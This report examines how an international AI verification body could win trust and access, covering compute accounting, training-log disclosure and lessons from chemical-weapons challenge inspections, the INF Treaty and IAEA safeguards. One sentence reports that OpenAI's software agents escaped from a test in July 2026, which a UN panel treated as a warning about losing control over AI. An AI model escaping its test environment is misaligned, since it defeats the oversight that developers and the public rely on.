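# How an international AI verification body could earn trust and access

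## What an AI verification body would check, and why access is hard to get

An international AI verification body would check whether states and companies keep specific commitments about how they build and use artificial intelligence (AI). As of December 2026, no international body has inspection powers over AI, but pressure to create one grew during the year. In October, about 400 scientists asked for an international body to oversee containment standards and incident reports, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. A month earlier, six US companies had signed a White House accord with no formal means of enforcement.

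Developers train an AI model by passing huge quantities of text and other data through specialised chips. These chips and the processing they do are usually called compute. Training produces a very large set of learned numbers, called the model weights, and anyone who copies them has the model. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) uses thousands of high-end chips running for several months as its yardstick for large-scale work, and notes that by early 2025 frontier development was already nearing hundreds of thousands of chips.

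Verification means checking evidence to judge whether a party is keeping a specific commitment. Monitoring is the continuing collection of information about an activity, whether or not there is a rule to check it against. For example, inspectors could monitor a data centre with a camera, then verify a signed declaration of chip numbers by comparing it with the footage. The inspected party is the state or company whose activity is being examined. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues say verification should detect violations, deter them, and let a party that keeps the rules show publicly that it does. The third purpose matters a good deal for access because it gives an honest state a reason to let inspectors in.

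### What there is to check

Chips are the easiest place to begin because they are physical objects that inspectors can count. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe inspectors who visit data centres, count the chips and set up cameras so that none leaves unnoticed. This needs no new technology. A more advanced system would check roughly where each chip is by timing its responses to servers around the world, though anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could fake those responses. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips through the supply chain than search for hidden data centres. The supply chain is narrow, with a single manufacturer, TSMC, making about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*.

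Inspectors need to know what chips are being used for as well as where they are, and the proposed method is compute accounting. A data centre keeps a register of the jobs its chips have run, inspectors confirm the entries, and the unexplained remainder has to be too small for a forbidden training run. Suppose, with invented figures, that a site has 10,000 chips, which supply 21.6 million chip-hours over 90 days. If inspectors can account for 20 million, then 1.6 million remain, and a forbidden run that needs 5 million cannot have happened at that site alone. It could have been split across four such sites, which together have 6.4 million unexplained chip-hours, because distributed training increasingly lets separate data centres train a model together.

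Inspectors can account for all relevant compute only if they know about every site that matters. Baker and colleagues therefore divide verification into two tasks, confirming that the declared uses of compute are what the inspected party claims and confirming that there are no undeclared ones. The second task is much harder. As Harack and colleagues point out, a state can prove that it has a capability by demonstrating it, but has no comparable way to prove that it lacks one. Because the number of chips is finite, every chip-hour that inspectors account for leaves less room for a secret programme, though secret chip production would make the count inaccurate.

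A body could also check whether a developer announced a large training run before starting it. The UN Scientific Advisory Board outlines a scheme in which the developer notifies its government or an international body, and the company that supplies the compute confirms the notice before granting access to the chips.

The body would also check the model itself through evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves, such as how far it would help someone obtain a weapon of mass destruction. Scher and Thiergart see three difficulties: making sure the tested model is the one the developer really uses, keeping the test secure for both sides, and having tests that work. A right of inspection helps with the first two but not the third, which depends on the state of the science.

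Finally, a body might ask whether a company follows its own stated safety practices. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that auditors test models, interview staff, and read decision logs, incident reports and internal risk assessments. They sort audits into four levels of assurance. The best current practice reaches the lowest level, and an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest. They judge that the upper two levels are not yet feasible.

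These checks don't show whether the rule is a good one. A model could still be dangerous even if inspectors proved that it stayed under an agreed compute limit. Baker and colleagues treat choosing the rules as a separate, unsolved problem.

### How it differs from a panel, a standards body and a regulator

A scientific panel, such as the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, assesses the state of knowledge but does not carry out inspections. When OpenAI's software agents escaped from a test in July 2026, the panel called it a warning of how people could lose control over AI, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* The panel did not need a right to enter the company to issue that warning.

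Trager (2026), in *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, the Greek version of an essay for *Foreign Affairs*, proposes a standards body for AI, which would write rules for others to adopt. Trager says companies would not have to admit international inspectors. The proposal is modelled on the world bodies for civil aviation and shipping and on the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which works against money laundering. These organisations assess whether governments regulate companies properly. Trager notes that such a body could read American laws and executive orders to find out whether Washington makes AI companies report incidents, and would not need to send anyone to California.

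The literature does not always keep these roles apart. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classifies both the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear material, and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) under the institutional model of a "standards and monitoring organisation". Their access differs greatly, since IAEA inspectors go into nuclear plants while the FATF sends no technical experts into banks.

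A national regulator can compel companies to grant access and can punish those that refuse. But its power stops at the border, and a rival state has little reason to trust what it reports about companies in its own country. An international verification body would have to produce findings that rival states believe, usually without the power to punish. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, which is mainly about American arrangements, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) propose that a verifier's findings count as evidence and that regulators and courts reach the verdict. In nuclear inspection, the IAEA similarly looks for violations and refers apparent ones to states, chiefly through the UN Security Council.

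### Who holds the secrets, and whom they fear

Companies hold the weights and fear that a competitor could obtain them and get a finished model without paying to train it. Their governments fear that a rival state will do the same or tamper with the model. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) ranks company information by the security risk of sharing it and by what an auditor loses without it. The riskiest information is also what an auditor needs to vouch for the model itself. An auditor who sees only written policies can judge what the company intends, but not whether the policies work.

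Training methods can be harder to protect than weights. A thief has to get a very large file out of the building to steal weights, but a method may fit in a sentence that an inspector can remember. The company therefore has to worry about the body's own staff, including honest ones who later take a job with a competitor. Brundage and colleagues mention a related worry, that information will spill over between AI companies that share auditors.

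Inspecting customer data affects people who are not party to any agreement. Privacy law can forbid a company to hand over some datasets, even to inspectors it trusts. Export controls can also bar foreign nationals from certain technical information, which is a problem for an international body because most of its inspectors will be foreigners in any country they visit.

Military uses of AI are the hardest case. Harack and colleagues assume that armed forces and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that even a list of chip locations would then be sensitive because an attacker could use it. An inspection may also expose a state's weakness, for example if the state has been bluffing about its strength. Harack and colleagues cite Saddam Hussein, who kept obstructing the UN Special Commission's weapons inspectors in Iraq because he feared they would disclose how his regime's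 security apparatus worked and help foreign powers attack it. To outsiders, such obstruction looks much like an attempt to hide a weapon.

### The inspector and the training log

Harack and colleagues describe a transparency-security trade-off, in which the openness that demonstrates compliance can also make the inspected party less secure. Sharing a training log, the record a developer keeps during a training run, is one example.

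Suppose that a treaty forbids any training run above 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and a company declares a run of 6 × 10²⁵. An inspector could read that total straight from the log. But the company wrote the log, so the inspector has to test the total against something else. For a standard model there is a common rule of thumb, in which tokens are the word-pieces that make up the training text:

operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

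With 500 billion weights and 20 trillion tokens, this gives 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 6 × 10²⁵, which matches the declaration. The inspector now knows the size of the model and the amount of data, both of which competitors would like to know. The company might have invented those figures too. One way to check is to re-run part of the training and see whether the same results appear, which requires the model's design, settings and data. The treaty only required the inspector to confirm that the run stayed under the limit, but the inspector could now also explain to a competitor how to repeat it.

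Harack and colleagues say the harm from disclosure depends on how sensitive the information is, how much the check reveals beyond what the rule requires, and how much rivals already know from satellites and spies. In the training-log case, nearly all the harm comes from information the rule doesn't require, which is why engineers are working on methods that would show an inspector the result of the check and hide the rest. If states see no acceptable way to limit this extra disclosure, they may forgo verification altogether. The Biological Weapons Convention has no verification protocol, in part because defensive and offensive research look so alike that inspectors would have had to gather information across the civilian biotechnology industry, possibly including trade secrets.

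Kalkar and colleagues warn that too little protection for company secrets will deter companies from granting access, and that too much will let them withhold information or suppress findings. They add that nobody has a tested standard for the right amount of protection.

### Credibility, access and the starting problem

Whether a company hands over such a log depends partly on what it thinks of the organisation asking for it. A verification body's credibility depends on its competence, impartiality and discretion. It has to be able to reach the right answer, reach the same answer on the same evidence whoever is being inspected, and keep everything else it learns confidential. The inspected party worries most about discretion. Its rivals will never see the log, so they have to rely on the competence and impartiality of the people who did.

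Competence and impartiality can conflict. The people who understand frontier models best have often worked for the companies that make them, and Brundage and colleagues note that many hold shares in those companies. Countries have the same problem. A state with leading AI companies has the expertise, but the Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* argues that it would be less trusted as a verifier because it could go easy on its own companies or use inspections to spy on rivals' methods. The article recommends Australia, which has no frontier models, but concedes that Beijing would hardly see an American ally as neutral.

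Access has three parts too: a legal right to see something, practical entry to the place or system where it is, and the ability to interpret it. An evaluator can easily have one without the others. Most outside evaluators of AI models today have some entry but no right to it; companies invite them in and largely set the terms. Kalkar and colleagues describe a case in which Michigan's state auditors had the reverse problem. The auditors could request data about an algorithmic system at the state's unemployment agency, but the agency depended on an outside developer and failed to supply complete and timely records. Entry is worth very little in this field without the ability to interpret what is there. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a human inspector in the same room as a computer learns essentially nothing about its computations without special tools.

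A new body therefore struggles to get access, because a company or defence ministry deciding whether to open its logs will want to know how the body has treated secrets before, and it has never held any. Without access, the body can still show its competence on public models, and its rules on hiring and funding give some evidence of its impartiality. But it cannot show that it keeps secrets until someone trusts it with some. The first company or ministry to do so also takes the largest risk, since a developer cannot recall weights once they are out of its control.

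Nuclear inspectors had decades to earn trust, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* stresses that AI is moving too fast for a verification body to do the same. Whoever grants access first will need a reason other than the body's past conduct. A law might require it, or the first secret they reveal might be minor enough to risk.

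## Rights of entry and the limits placed on inspectors

International inspectors can enter a country only if its government consents. A treaty lets the government give that consent once, when it joins, for inspections that may come years later. A government that then turns inspectors away breaks its commitment, and the other members can hold that against it. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans chemical weapons and has been in force since 1997, has unusually detailed rules on inspectors' access. Its 193 member states agree to admit inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague.

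### Declarations and routine inspections

Each member of the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) declares any chemical weapons it holds and the industrial plants that handle chemicals listed in the convention's three schedules. Schedule 1 contains substances with little or no peaceful use, such as the nerve agent sarin. Members also declare plants that make other organic chemicals in bulk. Mathews writes in *The First Review Conference of the CWC* that Iraq had used such plants in its weapons programme in the 1980s.

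OPCW inspectors visit a selection of the declared plants to check the declarations. The 2003 programme had 132 of these routine industry inspections: 16 at Schedule 1 sites, 38 at Schedule 2 sites, 18 at Schedule 3 sites and 60 at the bulk producers. The system started slowly because it depends on members' paperwork. Mathews reports that only 36% of first declarations arrived on time. At the end of 1999, more than two years after the convention took effect, 26% of members still hadn't submitted one.

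For some sites, a facility agreement settles the practical details before inspectors arrive. The US regulations that contain *Clarification of Possible Non-Compliance with the Convention; Challenge Inspection Procedures* list documents that can accompany such an agreement, including procedures for photography, the OPCW's confidentiality policy and the host's own rules for controlling information. *Chemical Industry Inspections*, from India's National Authority CWC, makes the authority's escorts, who accompany the inspectors, responsible for clearing up inspectors' doubts and protecting the plant's confidential information.

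### A challenge inspection, hour by hour

Routine inspections cover only the sites a state has declared, so a state could pass every one and make nerve agent somewhere else. Challenge inspections exist for that case. Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention (*Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site) lets any member request an inspection of any place in another member's territory or under its control, and the other member must permit it. Only states can make the request. The head of the OPCW (2025) reminded members in October that its staff cannot start an investigation themselves.

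An annex to the convention, *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, sets out the procedure. A state that wants an inspection writes to the Director-General, who heads the OPCW's staff, and at the same time to the Executive Council, a committee of 41 member states. The requesting state names the state it wants inspected, the point of entry, the size and type of the site, and the rule it thinks has been broken, and gives the information behind its suspicion. It can hold back the exact location until shortly before the inspectors travel.

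The council then has 12 hours to stop the inspection if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Stopping it requires the votes of three-quarters of all members, or 31 out of 41, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. An absence therefore has the same effect as a vote to let the inspection proceed. Asada concludes in *The Challenge Inspection System of the Chemical Weapons Convention* that an inspection would go ahead almost automatically once a state requested it.

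The inspected state learns the inspection site at least 12 hours before the inspectors land. No inspector may be a national of either state in the dispute. The accusing state may send an observer, whom the inspected state can refuse.

The next argument is likely to be about the site's boundary. The accuser draws a perimeter at least ten metres outside any building. The inspected state can propose a different one, but it must contain the whole requested area, so the state can enlarge the site but not shrink it. Tucker (2002), in *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, writes that a state might want a larger perimeter to keep inspectors further from sensitive buildings while they wait outside, or to have more places to hide things.

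The deadlines run from the team's arrival at the point of entry:

| Latest time | What must have happened |
|---|---|
| 12 hours before arrival | The inspected state has the request and the location |
| 12 hours after arrival | It has started recording vehicles that leave the site |
| 24 hours | It has accepted the requested perimeter or proposed another |
| 36 hours | It has brought the team to the perimeter |
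| 108 hours | It has given access inside the requested perimeter |

Inspectors may wait up to 108 hours for entry, with 36 hours to reach the perimeter and up to 72 hours of negotiation there. The inspection itself can last 84 hours, or longer if the inspected state agrees. Deadlines are tighter at declared industrial plants, where the team must reach the perimeter within 24 hours and the briefing before entry can take no more than three hours.

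Including the 12 hours' notice, a state can have about five days to prepare an undeclared site. Inspectors watch the exits once they reach the perimeter, but may not search people or private cars leaving the site. Asada cites experts who think the delay is tolerable because instruments can find traces of chemical production in a reaction vessel even after extensive washing. Marc-Michael Blum, a former OPCW official, was less confident about a 2026 case involving a toxin. He told Meduza in *Europe says it has proof Russia fatally poisoned Alexey Navalny* that an ordinary laboratory had probably made the substance and could easily remove the traces before inspectors came.

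The two opinions are compatible, since one is about large-scale production and the other is about a small amount of poison. Computer records are closer to Blum's case. An operator could delete a training log or a set of model weights well within five days, and someone could carry a copy of the weights off the site on a small drive. An AI agreement with the same timetable would therefore need records that the operator could not change without being detected.

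### Managed access in practice

Inside the perimeter, inspectors negotiate with the inspected state over what they will see in each place, an arrangement known as managed access. The state may remove papers from offices, cover equipment, log off computers, or limit chemical tests to whether a listed chemical is present. It may open only a random selection of rooms, and in exceptional cases it may admit just one inspector. If it withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that the hidden object is unrelated to the suspected violation. For example, it could lift part of a cover or let an inspector look in from a doorway. Inspectors must start with the least intrusive methods they consider acceptable and may not keep irrelevant material.

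Evidence on how well this works comes from exercises. After British trial inspections at government sites, the Foreign Office's John Walker reported that no building was too sensitive for some form of access. He also found that hosts could be so helpful that inspectors suspected they were being led. In another British exercise, the person playing the accuser's observer had orders to collect intelligence. The hosts shut the observer in a small room, and the observer called a press conference to accuse them of a cover-up.

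Tucker brought together 28 experts from eight countries to work through a fictional inspection. The host offered access to five of the 15 rooms in a research laboratory, chosen at random. If only one room held the evidence, inspectors would miss it two times out of three. Some experts thought random selection suited identical storage bunkers better than a laboratory, and several wanted inspectors to walk past all 15 open doors before choosing their five.

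Chemical analysis was also difficult. In 84 hours, a team could collect and analyse only about five to seven samples on site. The OPCW's instruments ran software that hid part of each result to protect trade secrets. At the strictest of its five settings, the software showed only whether a Schedule 1 chemical was present, so the chemist could not tell how close the match was or even whether the machine was working. The proceedings suggest a simpler protection: running the full analysis while the host's representatives watch.

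The OPCW did not recruit specialists in forensic computing, and the host could restrict access to computerised records. Chemical inspectors can work around this because they can also examine drums, pipes and waste water. At a data centre, a host could hide nearly everything the inspectors came to examine by logging off its systems and covering its computers.

### Why no state has requested one

Mathews recalls that in 1992 some people expected at least three or four requests a year for challenge inspections. None had been made by July 2025, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025), and Meduza described the mechanism as still unused in early 2026.

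At the convention's first review conference, in 2003, the United States said it believed Iran had stockpiled chemical weapons, yet it did not ask for an inspection. Asada suggests several reasons. Inspectors might find nothing, and the public would take that as proof of innocence. The request could reveal how the accuser got its information. The accused might also retaliate by requesting an inspection of the United States. A 1998 US law lets the president refuse inspections on national security grounds, but the convention contains no such right, so a refusal would be a breach.

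Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari write in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* that states tend not to use challenge inspections against a violator backed by a great power.

The OPCW's milder explanation is that members have asked for other kinds of mission. Over the past decade it has run special operations in Syria, Iraq, Malaysia, Germany, Ukraine and Britain. Barry de Vries makes a similar point about Syria in the Lieber Institute's *The Alleged Poisoning of Alexei Navalny* (2026). *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the US-led coalition should have requested a challenge inspection there instead of launching air strikes in April 2018.

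These missions mostly followed the use or threatened use of a chemical, when there may be victims and samples to examine. They are a much weaker explanation in cases of suspected secret production, such as the American accusation against Iran. Fear of retaliation, or of an inspection that finds nothing, seems a more persuasive explanation in those cases, and both fears would apply to a government that suspected a rival of hiding an AI training run.

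States can also use the convention's gentler clarification procedure, which gives the accused state ten days to answer questions. In February 2026 five European governments accused Russia of killing the opposition politician Alexei Navalny with a toxin. They requested clarification on 5 March, and Russia replied on 13 March, according to the OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524 (Dated 4 May 2026)* (2026). In November, in the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, Britain asked members to support an OPCW effort to identify who was responsible for chemical attacks in Ukraine.

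If a state did request a challenge inspection, the team might struggle to reach the site. By the end of May 2025, 51 of the 193 members had not named a point of entry, and 107 had not said which radio frequencies inspectors could use. The treaty requires members to provide both pieces of information.

Members disagree about whether to make challenge inspections more common. Britain has argued that they deter violations only if states see them happen reasonably often. India compared them to entering somebody else's house and said they should not become routine. In 2000, South Africa proposed a technical inspection as a step between routine and challenge inspections. Britain had suggested a similar inspection in 1989 that involved no accusation, but developing countries thought it too close to a challenge inspection. The IAEA later adopted a comparable right for nuclear sites.

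For AI, Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose that an unexplained pattern of computing automatically trigger an inspection, without any state having to accuse another. This would remove the political risk of being the first to accuse. The parties would still have to agree beforehand on what counts as unexplained, and a low threshold would send inspectors to many compliant sites.

### Entry between rivals

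The United States and the Soviet Union found another way to avoid accusations in the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which let each side station inspectors permanently in the other's territory. For 13 years, 30 American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia and watched every truck that left, to confirm that none carried a banned SS-20 missile. Soviet inspectors monitored the Hercules plant in Utah in the same way.

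Both governments could easily assess the exchange because each accepted monitors at one of its own plants in return for posting monitors at one of the other's. If either had expelled the other's monitors, it would have risked losing access for its own. The inspectors' job was also limited to checking what passed through the gate, which suited missiles because they are large and have to leave by road. Monitors at a data centre could count chips going in and out in the same way, but they would learn nothing about the training run inside, and a finished model could leave through a cable.

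Reciprocal inspection becomes harder to manage as more countries take part. The Chemical Weapons Convention's 193 members form 18,528 pairs, and most of them have no comparable plants to exchange. In a database of 99 verification arrangements from 33 treaties, Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that countries in two-party treaties relied on each other's inspectors in 95% of cases, while treaties with more members used inspectors from an institution in 47.4% of cases. They argue that a neutral staff is easier to coordinate and that governments would have more difficulty dismissing its findings as political. An agreement between the United States and China could therefore copy the INF Treaty's reciprocal inspections, while a wider one would probably need a common inspectorate.

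### How many inspections are enough

Suppose that an AI agreement covers 100 declared data centres and that five of them hide a violation. Inspectors pick 20 sites at random, and an inspection always finds a violation if there is one. The inspectors leave out 80 sites, so the first violating site escapes with probability 80/100. If it does, 79 of the remaining 99 sites are uninspected, and the second escapes with probability 79/99. Continuing for all five gives:

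chance of missing every violation = 80/100 × 79/99 × 78/98 × 77/97 × 76/96 ≈ 0.32

The chance of catching at least one is therefore 1 − 0.32, or about 68%. Inspectors would have to visit 45 sites to raise it to 95%. If only one site were in violation, 20 inspections would find it 20% of the time.

Much depends on the assumption that an inspection always finds a violation if there is one. If managed access let each violating site conceal its violation half the time, 20 inspections would have only about a 41% chance of catching at least one. Sites must also be chosen at random and given too little notice to clean up.

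The calculation covers only declared sites, because inspectors draw their sample from the list of those sites. Even if they visited all 100 and were certain to find every violation there, they could not select a secret 101st data centre. A government that plans to cheat therefore has a reason to leave the site off the list. To find it, inspectors need other evidence, such as chip sales or satellite images, and a right to enter undeclared sites.

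Nor can anyone calculate whether 68% is good enough. The United States and the Soviet Union faced this problem in early 1963, when they were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit some of the doubtful sites. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States asked for seven, according to an article in War on the Rocks.

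Neither number came from a technical calculation. In a hypothetical year with 100 doubtful tremors, one of them a real test, three random visits would have a 3% chance of finding it and seven would have a 7% chance. Either plan would have relied on picking the most suspicious tremors and on the risk of being caught to deter cheating. According to War on the Rocks, the numbers reflected how much uncertainty each government would tolerate. Each extra visit would have given more assurance but also another opportunity for espionage. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty wording, and the comprehensive ban failed. The treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests, the only category that needed intrusive inspection.

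Negotiators of an AI agreement could reach the same compromise and limit only what outsiders can check from a distance. War on the Rocks describes a difficulty that the negotiators of 1963 did not have. Better AI tools would help inspectors detect a forbidden training run, but they would also help a rival extract secrets from the inspection data, including data it had stored years earlier. These tools could therefore make the inspected state less willing to admit inspectors.

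### What an AI agreement would have to specify

Most of the chemical rules have an equivalent for AI, but some need substantial changes. An agreement would have to settle at least the following:

- Which sites are open to inspection. A training run split between data centres has no single perimeter to walk round. Some chips will also be in countries outside the agreement. The chemical convention covers a member's military bases abroad, but if the host country hasn't joined, the member need only show that it took all necessary measures to get the inspectors in. A company that rents chips abroad would create a similar gap.

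- Which records inspectors can read. Chemical inspectors compare production logs with overtime sheets, purchase orders and invoices, looking for inconsistencies. The equivalents for AI would include job logs, chip purchases and electricity use. The scheme in War on the Rocks would require companies to keep tamper-evident records, meaning records that reveal any later change.

- Whom inspectors can interview, and who else may be present. The OPCW's staff preferred not to hand over questions in advance, and Tucker notes that people may say more in an informal conversation. Inspectors also need their own interpreters. At a mock inspection in Brazil, some of the team spoke Spanish but none spoke Portuguese, and they understood about three-quarters of what they heard.

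- How much notice a site receives, in hours. If operators keep tamper-evident records, a few days may do little harm. Without them, even the minimum 12 hours in the chemical convention could be too long.

- What equipment inspectors can bring. A host can spend four to six hours examining a chemical team's devices at the point of entry. AI inspectors would also bring software, and a program that can read a log might be able to copy it or interfere with the machine. The host would need time to examine the code, and the inspectors would need a way to confirm that nobody had altered it afterwards.

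- When a state can refuse a named inspector. Members of the chemical convention can exclude some inspectors in advance. A deadline for objections would stop a state from delaying a team by rejecting its members one at a time. The chemical rule on observers is also useful here: the host can refuse the accuser's observer, but the final report records the refusal.

- How domestic law binds private companies. A treaty commits governments, and companies own most of the data centres and models. If the owner of an American site refuses a chemical inspection, the government needs a criminal warrant, and a site with three unwilling owners needs three. Asada describes a weaker system in Japan, which fines owners who refuse and so leaves more chance that the inspection never happens. The chemical convention allows for such limits, requiring only as much access as a state's constitution permits. An AI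 agreement could reduce the problem by making every member pass a law, before the first inspection, that obliges developers, cloud providers and chip owners to let inspectors in.

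## How existing agencies moved from simple to sensitive work

The IAEA began applying safeguards, its system of accounts, seals, cameras and inspections for nuclear material, at one research reactor in Japan in 1959. It did not adopt rules letting inspectors routinely visit buildings with no declared nuclear material until 1997. The seismologists who prepared for a nuclear test ban and the auditors of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) also started with modest tasks and later took on harder ones. These histories are probably the best evidence on whether a new inspection body can earn access by starting small, although political crises and pressure from powerful states affected all three.

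### The IAEA's first reactors

The IAEA started small, but not by design. David Fischer helped negotiate the agency's founding treaty, the Statute, and worked there for more than two decades. In *Looking back*, he recalls that President Eisenhower had four main tasks in mind when he proposed the agency in 1953, above all shrinking the American and Soviet stocks of bomb material. When the agency opened in 1957, it had no prospect of carrying out any of the four soon.

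The IAEA Statute gave inspectors access "at all times to all places and data", but only where the agency had supplied something or a state had asked for inspection. The United States had persuaded Thailand to propose the clause allowing states to volunteer their own plants for inspection. Fischer wrote in the IAEA Bulletin (1997) that most of those present thought this naive, because they believed no sane government would inflict inspections on itself. The clause later became the legal basis for inspecting the many countries that have renounced nuclear weapons.

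The agency's board of governors, made up of selected member states, first had to decide whether to employ inspectors at all. Fischer's *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency* records that in June 1958 the board rejected, by 17 votes to 6, an Indian proposal to delay creating a safeguards division. Japan and Canada then tried to break the deadlock. Japan offered a research reactor for which Canada had more or less donated the uranium, and in January 1959 the board approved rules for that single reactor by 16 votes to 2.

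General rules followed in January 1961 with the IAEA's *The Agency's Safeguards* (INFCIRC/26). They covered only reactors with a thermal output below 100 megawatts, in practice mostly research reactors. They excluded mines and exempted any state with no more than 200 grams of plutonium or equivalent material. Inspectors could test whether a plant's measuring instruments worked, but without reference to their design. The rules provided for a general review after two years.

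A companion document required at least a week's notice before a routine inspection and let each government veto individual inspectors. Fischer writes that many governments were still shocked at the idea of admitting foreigners to their most advanced research sites. They accepted it because they wanted reactors and fuel, and the suppliers could make inspection a condition of sale.

Richer countries had alternatives to IAEA inspection. A 1959 agreement with the United States left inspection in most of Western Europe to the European Atomic Energy Community (EURATOM), and the IAEA did not inspect there until 1978. The Soviet Union therefore could not expect to learn about West Germany's nuclear industry through the IAEA and had no reason to help the agency. Instead, it sided with India and other critics of inspection.

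### Larger plants and a Soviet reversal

In June 1963 the Soviet ambassador surprised the IAEA's board by saying that his country had always regarded safeguards as the agency's most important task. The Soviet Union then voted to extend safeguards to reactors of any size. Fischer thinks the underlying cause of this shift was Soviet worry about West Germany's nuclear programme, though he also mentions the thaw after the Cuban missile crisis and Soviet regret at having helped China towards a bomb.

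With both superpowers in favour, the rules expanded quickly. The board gave final approval to covering large reactors on 26 February 1964. A new system, INFCIRC/66, replaced the old one in 1965. The board extended it to cover plants that separate plutonium from used fuel in 1966 and plants that make fuel in 1968. Unlike the later rules, INFCIRC/66 set no limit on where inspectors could go inside a plant.

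The United States also decided to hand over to the IAEA its own inspections in countries that bought American reactors and fuel. All these countries except Japan objected strenuously. They knew the American inspectors and got on with them, while an IAEA inspector might come from a hostile state. But they still depended on American supplies, and many of their agreements were due for renewal, so they gave way. IAEA agreements covered 36 reactors in 11 states in mid-1964 and 78 reactors in 32 states by mid-1970.

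The agency also practised on hosts that had little to fear from it. In 1962 it arranged to inspect three research reactors and a power reactor in the United States, at the American government's invitation. In 1967 it sent ten inspectors to a plant at West Valley, New York, for its first inspection of plutonium separation. They accounted for all but 0.3% of the nuclear material that passed through the plant. The exercise tested the method before the agency had to use it in a country that might be hiding something, though it did nothing to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, because the United States already had them.

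### West Germany, Japan and the "strategic points"

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 went much further. It required states without nuclear weapons to place all the nuclear material in their peaceful programmes under IAEA safeguards, an arrangement often called full-scope safeguards. The five states that already had nuclear weapons did not have to do this. West Germany and Japan were building nuclear industries to compete with American and British ones, and would have to admit inspectors while their competitors did not.

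The US State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research reported that West Germans feared inspectors from Communist countries would carry out industrial espionage. According to *Cablegram from Mission to the United Nations to Department of External Affairs*, a German ambassador claimed that the matter was settled, but a West German official named Ramisch contradicted him. Ramisch said that German companies still worried about plants that make or process fuel, because small changes to a fuel's specifications could be worth a great deal in the long run. He added that some American companies felt the same.

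American officials doubted this explanation. A briefing paper of April 1967, *The Non-Proliferation Treaty and Germany*, attributes all the German objections to an unspoken reluctance to give up atomic weapons for good without some progress towards German reunification. Both motives may have been real. The Germans put serious research into inspection methods that would reveal less, which would have been strange if their concern about espionage had been only a pretext.

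On 2 December 1967 President Johnson announced that the United States would accept IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear plants except those with direct national security significance. Britain made a similar offer two days later. President Carter later explained that Johnson had wanted to show that inspection would put no country at a commercial disadvantage. The American offer conceded less than it seemed to, because the government decided which plants counted as national security, and Carter did not send the resulting agreement to the Senate until 1978. The Carnegie Endowment (2013) notes that political and economic realities compromised the hope of equal treatment. All five nuclear-armed members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty eventually signed voluntary agreements, but these never imposed the same duties that the treaty placed on other members.

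Germany and Japan got more from the detailed rules. A committee open to all IAEA members wrote these between June 1970 and March 1971 in INFCIRC/153, which drew heavily on work at the Karlsruhe nuclear research centre in West Germany. The EURATOM countries secured a rule that inspectors on routine visits would go only to "strategic points" agreed beforehand. In a plant that separates plutonium, for example, these might be the places where used fuel enters and plutonium leaves. An inspector could measure both flows without studying the chemistry in between.

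In return, the United States and the Soviet Union won a final text that lets IAEA inspectors make their own measurements as well as check that each country's own accounting system is working, which was all Japan had wanted. The text also keeps the agency's right to carry out special inspections, which are not limited to strategic points, when it finds a state's information inadequate.

The EURATOM countries and Japan refused to ratify the NPT until they knew exactly what inspection would involve. EURATOM kept its own inspectors, who would work alongside the IAEA's and spend more days at each plant. Japan, determined not to get worse terms, obtained a similar arrangement on condition that its national system became as effective and independent as EURATOM's. IAEA negotiators maintained that the special terms had a technical basis. Fischer calls this "a convenient fiction", since West Germany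 and Japan would not have joined otherwise. Both agreements came into force in 1977, nine years after the treaty opened for signature.

The fear of espionage seems to have faded with experience. In *Verification of a Chemical Weapons Convention*, a 1990 study from the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, Mullen found that the risk to commercial and other secrets had proved "relatively small and acceptable". Inspectors had by then made thousands of visits. But they had kept to agreed points and mostly counted material, so their record is weaker evidence of how they would handle a more intrusive job.

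### What the inspectors missed in Iraq

After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running three secret programmes to enrich uranium and another to design a bomb. Iraq belonged to the NPT, and the IAEA had been visiting its declared reactors twice a year. The IAEA's inspectors had been right about everything they were asked to check, and the declared bomb-grade fuel was still there. But the Tuwaitha research centre contained more than 80 structures besides the two inspected reactors, their fuel stores and a small fuel plant. Some of these housed central parts of the weapons programme, and routine inspections gave the IAEA no right to enter them.

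The agency's simpler tasks do seem to have drawn its attention away from hidden plants. Its main tool was material accounting, which works like a stock check in a warehouse:

unaccounted material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

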